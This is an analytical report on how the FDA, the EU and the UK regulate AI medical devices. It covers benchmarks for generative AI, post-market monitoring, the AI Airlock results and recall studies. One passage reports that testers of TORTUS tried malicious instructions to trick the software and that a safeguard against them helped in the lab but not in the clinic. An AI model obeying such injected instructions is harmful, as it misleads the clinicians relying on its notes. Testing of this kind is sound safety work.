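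For years, FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks has allowed some PMA and De Novo devices onto the market while questions about their effectiveness remain, if the maker collects data afterwards. But Lenz (2026), drawing on experience as a regulatory consultant, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

### An exam for generative AI

Generative AI makes all of these methods harder to use, because nobody can list every question users might ask or every answer the software might give. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that this range "may be too large" for the usual testing of inputs and outputs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency asks 26 questions in the paper about what to do instead.

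None of this is policy. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence makers will need. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance followed years later, so formal rules for generative AI could also take years.

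The paper places each software function on a grid, with independence on one axis and potential harm on the other. The least independent software only gives information, such as a risk score for future heart trouble. At successively higher levels, software tells someone what to do, acts under a professional's supervision, and acts alone. The harm axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

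According to Crowell & Moring, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with equal independence. Advice can also be riskier than action. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA puts advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care high.

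Makers would then test the product roughly as medicine tests doctors, with exams followed by supervised practice. The exams are benchmarks, fixed sets of test cases that the software can work through quickly without patients. Next, "clinical confirmation" checks the software in real or realistic care. Makers would have to test the finished product, with its instructions, safety checks and screens, because a good score for the underlying language model is weak evidence of how well a product built on it will work.

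Whether the FDA has already authorised such a device depends on the definition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that it had not. Innolitics counts UpDoc's product, cleared in December 2025, as one. That product uses a language model for the conversation but a fixed protocol for the medical decisions.

### An insulin adviser on the grid

A phone assistant might talk to people with type 2 diabetes once a week and tell them how much long-acting insulin to take. It doesn't prescribe anything or control a pump, so on the first axis it directs an action without taking one. It ranks high on the second axis because too much insulin can make a person pass out or die. It may rank even higher because patients usually can't tell when the dose is wrong.

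The paper proposes ten areas for benchmarks, and nine clearly apply here. The test cases in the table are illustrations.

| What the FDA would examine | A test case for the insulin adviser |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger and seeking help | The patient sounds confused and sweaty but insists that everything is fine |
| Staying within its task | The patient pleads for advice on stopping an antidepressant |
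| Knowing when it is unsure | Four of the last seven glucose readings are missing |
| Medical knowledge | The patient has just started steroids, which raise blood sugar |
| Asking the right questions | The patient reports low readings but doesn't mention skipping dinner |
| Handling numbers | The patient gives a reading of 6.5, on target in the unit used in Europe and impossibly low in the American one |
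| Communicating clearly | The patient confuses "16" with "60" |
| Consistency | The same case comes up 20 times in different words |
| Performance across groups | The same case comes from speakers with different accents |

The tenth area covers software that plans and carries out tasks by itself, so it would apply if the company later let the assistant order insulin. Software fails the testing if it is so cautious that it sends everyone to the emergency department or refuses to answer reasonable questions.

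If a clinician needs six minutes to grade a conversation, grading 10,000 takes 1,000 hours. According to Innolitics, the FDA is open to letting another language model do some of the grading if that model is independent of both the product's maker and the company behind the product's underlying model. Clinicians might then grade only 1,000 conversations to check the grader, which would save 900 hours. But both models might make the same mistake, for instance about a rare drug interaction, and the grader would then miss it. Clinicians would therefore need to include some cases chosen for being unusual among their 1,000, as well as random ones.

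The paper lists five approaches to clinical confirmation, from checking the software on past records to a prospective study. Past records would show whether the assistant's doses match the ones doctors chose, although the doctors may have been wrong. Silent testing wouldn't work well because the assistant has to ask questions, but actors playing patients could answer them. Next, the assistant could talk to real patients, with a nurse approving every dose before the patient heard it.

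The last step is a prospective study, perhaps a randomised trial, which need not be long for this kind of product. In a trial that Stanford researchers reported in 2023, 32 patients adjusted their insulin over eight weeks, half of them with a voice assistant that followed fixed dosing rules. Those with the assistant reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while most of the others had not reached it after eight weeks. A trial that small can show faster dosing, but would reveal only the most common harms.

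It is unclear whether the insulin adviser would need such a trial. The paper says that not every product would, and Covington points out that it doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid requires. The paper also leaves open what the software should be compared with. For many devices it suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. WSGR, a law firm, reports that the FDA also asks about comparing the software with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be no care at all. An adviser slightly worse than a good specialist could still be a large improvement for someone who sees a doctor about insulin every three months, but perhaps not for someone with a diabetes nurse on call.

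### How much can monitoring catch?

The paper's most consequential idea is to have the FDA accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Makers would monitor their products in proportion to risk. They could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after every change, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for shifts in the patients or the data.

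Innolitics, a consultancy that builds monitoring systems for clients, argues strongly for trading studies before sale for monitoring afterward, and has pressed the FDA on this since 2024. It says that a study before sale tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring continues and catches failures that nobody predicted. A single study does become outdated quickly when the software keeps changing, but the argument is weaker for rare and serious errors.

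Suppose the insulin adviser has 10,000 users and gives each one recommendation a week, or 520,000 a year. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, that is 520 a year. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% would see about 430 recommendations a month and, on average, fewer than one dangerous error every two months. If an update doubled the error rate, they would see just under one a month, and it could take them a long time to be sure of the change.

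Monitoring can do better than this if the maker designs it for the purpose. Clinicians could review every case in which the assistant raised the dose soon after a low reading. The maker could also rerun 30,000 simulated conversations each night. If the error rate doubled, the maker would see about 60 errors instead of 30, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But simulated patients only make the mistakes their designers thought of, and a real patient may make another. The maker would still need benchmarks before sale, and some testing with real people, for errors that could kill someone within a day.

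The company that supplies the underlying model may also change it without the device maker's involvement. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes and whether a PCCP could cover them. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential files on their models' training data, known failures in health care and planned updates. Device makers could refer to a file without seeing it, so they would not each have to gather information they may be unable to get. But the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to take part. Device makers could create an incentive by choosing models that have a file, other things being equal.

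### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Commenters disagreed about how strict the tests should be and whether "competency" is the right thing to test.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but says that neither makers nor reviewers could place a product on them consistently. It asks for worked examples from different fields of medicine, and wants the grid to guide what evidence a product needs without deciding its legal class or route to market. This seems fair. Two reviewers could easily disagree about the difference between "your reading is above target" and "your reading is above target, and most people would raise the dose", a small change in wording that has a large effect.

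The Chamber also objects to talk of general competence. It would rather have makers show which tasks their software does reliably, where it fails and what they do about the failures. This is reasonable, because a doctor who passes an exam has probably also learned many things the exam didn't cover, but a language model can answer hard questions and fail at an easier, related one. In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the paper ties the benchmarks to the product's intended use. The dispute matters more for what a company may claim. "Passed the FDA's competency test" would suggest far more to a patient than "gave safe insulin doses in 2,990 of 3,000 simulated cases".

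The Chamber is less convincing on patient-facing products. It argues that software shouldn't count as riskier just because a patient uses it, and that what matters is whether a safeguard comes between the output and a medical decision. That is true of a tool that prepares questions for the next appointment. But with the insulin adviser, the patient is the last safeguard, and the paper argues that patients often can't check the answer.

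Lenz doubts that the FDA needs new vocabulary. In her view, benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more basic criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how makers should set requirements for software whose outputs vary, although the pass marks depend on those requirements. The insulin example supports her point. At a rate of ten dangerous doses in 3,000, 10,000 people using the software once a week would get more than 1,700 dangerous doses a year. Someone has to decide what rate is acceptable, and the maker has an interest in a lenient limit.

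After a 2024 advisory meeting, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed had already argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated regulatory routes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Both can be partly right, because benchmarks fit the present review process but Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Some lawyers also question the agency's authority over software that does a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, so an FDA exam modelled on licensing could leave it unclear who is in charge when the software makes decisions alone.

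Clinicians mostly accept risk-based testing but worry about who will do the monitoring afterwards. The AMA, the largest US doctors' association, calls for oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association, in earlier comments on monitoring, wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address hospitals' lack of infrastructure and resources. A rural hospital can't spare a doctor to grade conversations every week, but the maker can't do all the monitoring because the hospital holds the records of what happened to the patient. A workable arrangement would have the maker pay for the review and the hospital supply the data on patient outcomes.

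Patient advocates want more proof before these products are sold. In comments on generative AI for mental health, the consumer group Public Citizen called for randomised studies that are large enough to give a clear answer and have a proper comparison group. It also wants these products placed in the highest risk class by default. Robert Steinbrook, who directs its health research, had told the FDA's advisers in 2024 that patients are at risk "when companies cut corners" in developing such devices, according to Public Citizen's *Without FDA Regulation, AI Tech in Healthcare Poses Dire Risks to Patients*.

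Companies can object that this would keep small developers out and leave patients with unregulated chatbots. That is a stronger objection to the highest risk class, which costs much more, than to the trials. Depression often changes within weeks, and a trial would need only about 800 people to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. An AI therapist can treat that many people at once, so most of the time would be spent recruiting them and following them up. The trial would still be too small to measure any effect on suicide, so the maker would have to keep following patients after the product went on sale to measure that.

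## How do Europe and the United Kingdom strike the balance?

No European agency does the FDA's job for medical devices. In the European Union, the maker of a low-risk device declares for itself that the product meets the law. The maker of a riskier device hires a notified body, usually a private company, which a national authority has designated to check devices. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

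The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the notified body a reason to please its customer. The FDA charges fees too, but a company that dislikes the FDA's questions can't take its application to a rival agency. EU law limits the problem by having national authorities audit the notified bodies and by forbidding a maker from applying to two at once for the same review.

The notified body examines a clinical evaluation, in which the maker argues from clinical data that the device is safe, works as intended and benefits patients. This is a broader test than substantial equivalence in a 510(k), but the evidence isn't necessarily stronger. A maker can use published studies or data from an equivalent device, and for imaging software, much of the evidence can come from tests on archived records. Outsiders usually can't judge how strong the evidence is, because EU law requires a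 public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices.

### Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. Under the directives it replaced, makers could place much of their software in class I, where nobody outside the company checked it before sale. Rule 11 of the MDR moved a lot of that software into higher classes.

| What the software does | Class | Who checks it before sale |
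|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Notified body |
| Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or an operation | IIb | Notified body |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | Notified body |
| Most other medical software | I | The maker |

EU rules can be much stricter than those in the United States. EU guidance lists software that analyses images to guide acute stroke treatment as an example of class III, while the FDA clears stroke triage tools through the 510(k) route. The heart-risk calculator that the FDA excused from review in January 2026 would probably be at least class IIa in Europe if doctors used it to choose treatment.

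The fictional bleeding detector only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, so its maker might argue for a lower class than III. A notified body could respond that a patient whose scan stays at the bottom of the queue may die. Two notified bodies could reasonably disagree, and the class chosen would affect how much work the maker has to do.

### Too few reviewers

Only about 50 notified bodies can certify devices under the MDR, and not all of them handle software. By 2023 it was clear that they could not recertify all the older products in time. The EU therefore moved the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

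The extension kept useful products on the market, but it also lets some software that makers certified themselves before May 2021 stay on sale until the end of 2028 without approval from a notified body. A maker loses this extra time if it significantly changes the product's design or purpose, so it has a reason to leave an old program unchanged even if a better version is ready.

New products also have to wait. In surveys for the European Commission, the EU's executive, notified bodies have most often reported taking 13 to 18 months to issue a certificate. In the 2010 US survey of device companies, makers of high-risk devices said the whole European process took 11 months. The two figures cover different products, and both sources had an interest in the answer. The companies wanted to show how slow the FDA was, while notified bodies have reason to blame delays on incomplete applications,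 though makers tend to blame the notified bodies.

For a small company, the wait can cost more than the review. Suppose a notified body charges €350 an hour and takes 200 hours to review the file, for a fee of €70,000. A start-up that spends €100,000 a month on staff would pay €1.5 million in wages over a 15-month wait. Some of the staff would do useful work in the meantime, but a shorter wait would still help the company far more than a lower fee. It also wouldn't require weaker evidence.

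### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets extra duties for high-risk AI. A medical AI device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to check it, so Rule 11 also brings most diagnostic software under these duties.

Some of the Act's requirements repeat device law, which already requires makers to manage risks, run a quality system and document the product. Others are more specific to AI and require makers to use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, make the software keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Makers must also help users stay aware of automation bias, the over-reliance seen in the mammogram experiment.

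Hospitals must also assign trained people to oversee the software, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Device law covers much less of what happens inside the hospital, although many of the failures described earlier occurred there.

Device makers complain that two overlapping laws mean two sets of paperwork and more work for already understaffed notified bodies. The AI Act lets manufacturers combine the documents, and one notified body can check both sets of requirements if it has the right expertise. But a body qualified to review devices isn't automatically qualified to review AI, so the Act could lengthen the queue before it improves any product.

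### The Commission's plan to simplify

Under the AI Act as adopted, the duties for high-risk AI were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028, because the technical standards setting out how makers can comply were not ready.

On 16 December 2025 it proposed larger changes to device law itself. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists the parts that have drawn the most attention: lower risk classes for some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, new routes for breakthrough devices, and more predictable timelines for notified bodies. He complains that commentators have neglected the parallel changes for laboratory tests, which have the same legal force. Those changes matter for AI too, because EU law treats software that reads tissue slides as a laboratory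 test.

Two parts of the package matter most for AI. A new version of Rule 11 would let some software return to class I, where manufacturers could again certify it themselves. The package would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties would not apply directly, although the Commission could later add similar requirements to device law.

The case for this second change is good where the two laws have the same requirements, because patients gain nothing when a maker describes its risk controls twice. The case is weaker where device law has no equivalent, as with the hospital's duty to assign trained overseers. If those duties disappear and the Commission takes years to replace them, hospitals could have less guidance on how to supervise AI just as they install more of it.

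Makers would save money from these changes. Pharma Deutschland's *Medizinprodukte-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from a German industry association, welcomed many improvements in the summer draft report from the European Parliament's health committee. Notified bodies would lose income from renewals and from software that moved to class I, so they have a commercial reason to defend both checks. But they also see makers' files and know what the checks find. It would help if they published how often a five-year renewal reveals a problem that routine audits had missed. If this is rare, dropping renewals would free reviewers for new products at little risk. For patients and doctors, the main risk comes from the class I change, because they can't tell from a CE mark how carefully the maker tested its own software.

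The proposals had not become law by the start of December 2026. Parliament's health committee approved most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a final text.

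### Britain's older rules and borrowed approvals

The United Kingdom left the EU before the MDR took effect. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explains in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) that Northern Ireland follows the new EU regulations, but Great Britain still uses rules based on the old directives. The MHRA oversees devices in the UK, but private "approved bodies" do most of the checking before sale, much as notified bodies do in the EU.

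Since Great Britain has no Rule 11, more software can stay in class I. A national commission on healthcare AI found that makers self-declare many AI products as class I, which leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Experts advising the MHRA noted that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a class I device when it enters the market. A maker that understates its product's purpose can therefore avoid outside review, at least until someone complains.

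Britain saves time by accepting other regulators' work. A device with a valid CE mark can go on sale in Great Britain without a second review. This arrangement was due to end in 2028 or 2030, depending on which EU law the device met, but in 2025 the MHRA said it intended to consult on making it indefinite. The agency has also planned a route for some devices that regulators in the United States, Canada or Australia have already approved.

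Accepting foreign approvals avoids duplicate paperwork, and a small market might otherwise get products late or never. But Britain also takes on the weaknesses of the original review. If the FDA cleared a tool by comparing it with a predicate, British patients would be relying on a comparison made with American scans and doctors in mind. The MHRA could deal with much of this by accepting the foreign approval and asking for a few weeks of silent testing at British hospitals, which would be much quicker than a full review. If Britain relies on the EU, any software the Commission's plan moves into class I could also reach British patients without an outside check in either the EU or Britain.

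### What the AI Airlock tested

Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, to find out where its rules don't suit AI. The sandbox lets companies and regulators try out ways of testing a product under supervision. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* describes three settings: expert workshops, tests on a computer, and tests in a hospital. In the hospital tests, the AI runs alongside doctors and uses real patient data, but nobody uses its output to make decisions about patients.

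The Airlock therefore doesn't directly bring a product to patients any sooner. The MHRA says that being selected "does not constitute a regulatory approval", and companies pay for their own studies. The Airlock exposes patients to much less risk than TEMPO does, but it can't show whether a product improves their health.

The pilot attracted about 40 applications, roughly three quarters of them from companies with 50 or fewer employees. The MHRA chose five, but only four finished because one organisation became insolvent. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes what they tried.

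| Product | Test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Philips AutoImpression, which summarises radiology reports | Generated 4,000 artificial reports with a language model and had people and another model assess them | A model that checks another model may repeat its errors |
| SmartGuideline, which answers doctors' questions from official guidelines | Asked 436 medical questions | No invented answers, against 23 from a baseline model |
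| OncoFlow, which helps plan cancer care | Tried several ways of explaining the AI's reasoning | Doctors, patients and regulators need different explanations |
| FAMOS, which monitors other companies' AI | Reviewed 180 reports at two hospital sites | Staff at one site relied too much on the AI |

The SmartGuideline result is encouraging because the method is simple. The software looks up the relevant guideline passage before it answers. None of the 436 answers was invented, but the true rate of invented answers could plausibly be as high as one in 146. At that rate, 1,000 doctors each asking five questions a day would get about 34 invented answers daily. The maker would need a larger test, or good monitoring, to rule out a rate that high.

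FAMOS found over-reliance on the software at one hospital, a problem that accuracy tests can't detect. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributed. Two sites are too few to show how common the problem is, but the pilot shows that a hospital can look for it while the software is in use.

### Software that drifts beyond its purpose

The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and selected seven products from 51 applications. Its most useful result concerns TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Software that only transcribes or summarises for a clinician to review is not a medical device under current British rules, according to HTN's account of MHRA guidance, but software that suggests a diagnosis may be one.

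In real consultations, the testers found signs that TORTUS had gone beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of notes without active safeguards and 20% with them. The figures don't distinguish harmless extra remarks from dangerous errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Still, they are a problem for any system that relies on the maker's description of software to decide whether to review it, as the American, European and British systems all largely do.

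One safeguard, meant to stop people from tricking the software with malicious instructions, also did much better in the laboratory than in the clinic. It reduced the drift in computer tests, where testers tried such tricks, but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors weren't trying to trick the software. Another safeguard, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The FDA's proposed benchmarks could have a similar weakness, since a maker could do well on simulated attacks and still miss problems that arise in routine use.

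TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, or roughly one error in every 90 items it produced. Doctors at the workshops said they couldn't promise 99% accuracy in their own notes either. They also expected users to check less carefully as they came to trust the software. A doctor who finds one mistake in 90 items may soon stop looking, so better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch. The testers suggested tracking how long doctors spend on a note and how much of it they change. Both are easy to record, though a quick review may mean only that the note was good.

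In a workshop on Numan's weight-loss assistant, participants saw general diet advice as wellness. Once the product remembered a user's history and explained that person's blood results, it seemed more like a medical device, even though each feature looked low-risk alone. A regulator that reviews each new feature separately could miss this change. Participants paid attention to disclaimers when they discussed products in the abstract, but mostly judged concrete examples by what the product did.

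It can be hard to establish the right answer against which to judge medical software. A later version of the report, MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, describes Octopath, software that counts dividing cells in tissue samples. Octopath found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and a chemical stain suggested that many of the extra cells were in fact dividing. A regulator that treats the pathologists' count as correct would penalise the software for finding cells they missed. But if the regulator accepts every extra cell, it could approve software that makes cancers look more aggressive than they are. An independent laboratory test on a sample of cases would help to show which of the extra cells are dividing.

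The Airlock has now tested 11 products, enough to find problems but not to measure how common they are. Participants mostly wanted the MHRA to turn what it learned into clearer guidance. A third phase opened for applications in October 2026 and focuses on monitoring products after sale, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*.

### L-plates for AI

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group of doctors, regulators and technology experts. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence received 761 responses. About 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. People who answer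 such calls tend to have strong views, so these percentages don't represent the public, but they suggest that British experts and companies who follow the subject are not mainly asking for less evidence.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The best-known is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new AI product would first be used under close supervision at hospitals that can manage it, where its maker would gather evidence before getting fuller authorisation.

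Other recommendations would:

- monitor AI devices throughout their use
- let the public look up safety information about each device, including reported incidents
- reconsider which software makers can certify themselves
- let makers get planned changes authorised in advance
- give the MHRA stronger powers, including fines
- use contracts to divide responsibility between makers and hospitals

Doctors' and industry groups praised the plan, but the MHRA collected their comments under the heading of supportive quotes, so they don't show how much opposition there was. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that gaps in the rules had kept AI from fulfilling its potential. His comment implies that better regulation would increase the use of AI, much as stronger trials made doctors more willing to use a new stent. The device makers' association ABHI wanted proportionate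 and predictable rules. Haris Shuaib, who runs the company behind FAMOS, strongly backed continuous monitoring, which his company sells.

Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. If a clinician has to check a product's output for each of its first 1,000 patients, at three minutes per check, the work takes 50 hours. A large hospital could manage this for a few products, but not for 40 at once.

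The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) sets out the timetable. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and a consultation in 2027 on which products count as devices and how they should be classified. A full plan should follow by spring 2027. The government has committed only to "exploring" new routes for staged authorisation.

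Whether L-plates protect patients better than TEMPO does will depend on the details. The MHRA has not yet decided how long a product could stay at the first stage, whether its maker would need a control group, or what result would end the trial. The NHS could get a comparison group by staggering the start across hospitals, but someone has to plan that before the first hospital starts using the product.

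### Three differences from the United States

The table compares the rules as they stood at the start of December 2026, before any of the planned reforms.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | FDA staff | A notified body, or the maker for class I | An approved body, an EU notified body, or the maker for class I |
| What the maker usually has to show before sale | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Clinical evidence of safety, performance and benefit | Similar evidence under older rules, with more software in class I |
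| What happens after sale | Makers report serious problems and file again for significant changes, unless a PCCP covers them | Makers follow a surveillance plan, notified bodies audit them, and certificates last up to five years | Makers have had stronger surveillance duties since June 2025, but PCCPs are not yet part of the rules |

As the only reviewer, the FDA has the advantage of seeing every submission, so it could spot the pattern of holds that it cited against Harrison.ai. A notified body sees only its own customers' files and may miss a mistake that the whole industry is making. But a single change in FDA policy affects every product at once, as the January 2026 guidance did.

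The EU requires evidence before sale for the widest range of software that informs medical decisions, at least until the Commission's plan takes effect. The United States exempts more decision support, and Great Britain lets makers certify more products themselves. But a product that needs outside review in all three places may face similar tests in each, often on archived scans. Studies that compare device safety in Europe and America are a better guide to whether patients are safer than the number of approved products or the strictness of their classification.

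European makers must actively look for problems after a product is sold, while the American system depends more on someone reporting them. That should favour Europe, but only if makers can find out what happened to patients. An AI maker without access to hospital records has the same problem as the European doctors in the stent study. If the EU drops the five-year renewal, it will depend even more on makers' surveillance, so it would make sense to give makers and notified bodies access to outcome data first.

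## Are AI devices with less evidence recalled more often?

If weak testing lets faulty products onto the market, we would expect makers to recall devices with less evidence more often. Two research teams have tested this on the FDA's list of AI devices. In the raw numbers, makers recalled devices without a clinical study about three times as often as devices with one, but much of that gap may have other causes.

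### What "evidence" means in these studies

FDA documents described a clinical study for 56% of the AI devices on the list in August 2024, but they often left out the results. Among those 505 devices, Windecker and colleagues found a reported sensitivity for only 183 and a specificity for 176.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. The public summaries for 323 of them gave no study design. Only 53 devices had prospective data, six had a randomised trial and three had results on patient outcomes. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that gave one.

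The amount of evidence also varies by field. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices to a registered trial, but only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices. Across all fields, 28 of the 34 trials had accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

In the recall studies, the devices with clinical evidence therefore mostly had only a modest test of accuracy, while the others had no published test. Comparing the two groups cannot show how much a large prospective study or a randomised trial would help.

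### Sixty recalled devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events, or about three per recalled device.

The team found that devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the recall odds of other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls were rare, the odds are nearly the same as the probability. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of devices from other companies (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). Each estimate adjusts for the other factor, the medical specialty, and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

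A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but other teams' counts are similar. The benefit-risk study found that makers had recalled 40 of its 691 devices (5.8%).

Listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly, and say this needs further study. Another explanation is that listed companies include the big makers of scanners, whose products have more parts that can fail and far more users. A fault that occurs in one of every 20,000 scans would appear about 100 times a year in a product that processes 2 million scans, and somebody would probably complain. It would appear only about once a year in a product that processes 20,000, and the maker may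 never hear of it. The team did not adjust for hardware or for how widely hospitals used each device.

The study's most quoted figure is that 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That figure is a share of recall events, and only about 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year.

The comparison with other devices is also unreliable, because most AI devices are new. Suppose makers recall 3% of a group of devices in the first year and 1% in each later year. After three years, the first year accounts for three fifths of the recalls. After 11 years, it accounts for less than a quarter, although the devices are the same. The earlier research on 510(k) devices followed them for up to 12 years, while many AI devices had been on sale for only two or three.

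Still, the risk of recall seems highest in a device's first year. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices had their first recall in that year, another 3.1% in the next two years combined, and 1.7% in the two years after that. A monitoring programme with limited staff would benefit from concentrating on new products.

### From three to one down to 1.39

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues catalogued. Makers had recalled 43 of them by the end of August 2024.

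| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| FDA documents report a clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Documents state that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Documents do not mention whether there was one | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Recall rates differed threefold between devices with and without a study, and almost sixfold between devices with and without hardware.

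To separate these influences, the team built a statistical model of the time from authorisation to recall, using more than 30 characteristics of each device. The model's hazard ratios compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio was 4.45 (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66) for software combined with hardware. It was 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) for devices whose documents did not mention whether there was a study, compared with devices that had one.

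That interval is wide, ranging from a recall rate 16% lower than for devices with a study to one three and a half times as high. Ren and colleagues still describe the missing information as a risk factor, because they had decided to accept any result with at least an 80% probability of being above 1. That standard allows up to a one-in-five chance that the true effect is zero or in the opposite direction.

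The 1.39 applies to devices with missing information, not to those whose makers said there was no study. The team estimated that a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a study, 4.9% if its maker reported having none, and 5.4% if the documents lacked this information. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

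### Why the gap shrinks

Hardware probably explains much of the link between missing studies and recalls. A scanner that uses AI to sharpen images may not need a clinical study, but it has locks, cables and moving parts that can fail. Such a device is more likely to lack a study and also more likely to be recalled, even if the missing study has nothing to do with the fault.

Hardware alone could produce nearly the whole gap in recall rates. Suppose that evidence makes no difference, and that 60% of the devices without a study include hardware, compared with 10% of those with one. At the recall rates in the table, makers would recall 8.1% of the devices without a study and 3.1% of those with one, close to the real figures of 7.8% and 2.6%. The 60% and 10% are guesses, because the published tables do not show how many devices in each group include hardware, but they are compatible with the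 totals.

Older devices have also had more time to be recalled, and they tend to have less documentation. In the benefit-risk study, 52% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had summaries stating whether the data were retrospective or prospective, compared with 39% of earlier ones. Ren and colleagues' model deals with the age difference by following each device from its authorisation date. Lee and colleagues only separated devices from before 2020 from later ones.

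However, the adjusted figure may be too low. The model also adjusts for problems that emerged after sale, using reports to the FDA and field safety notices, in which makers tell European customers about a correction. If a poorly tested device has a fault, hospitals may report it, and that report may lead the maker to recall the device. Adjusting for such reports can therefore hide part of the effect of poor testing on recalls. A field safety notice may even announce the same correction that the FDA records as a recall.

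The method is also designed to pull weak effects towards zero, because with only 43 recalls and more than 30 characteristics, some characteristics would otherwise look important by chance. This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes a modest real effect look smaller.

Lee and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.8 is inconclusive because it leaves out hardware. It also isn't independent confirmation, since both teams took their devices from the FDA's list in 2024 and must have studied mostly the same ones. Devices without a published study may well have somewhat more recalls than similar devices with one, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

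### When more evidence goes with more recalls

Among devices that did have a study, the pattern runs the other way. These figures come from Windecker and colleagues' table of recalled devices.

| Design of the clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective | 193 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 | 3 (7.3%) |
| Randomised | 12 | 1 (8.3%) |
| Not stated | 259 | 8 (3.1%) |

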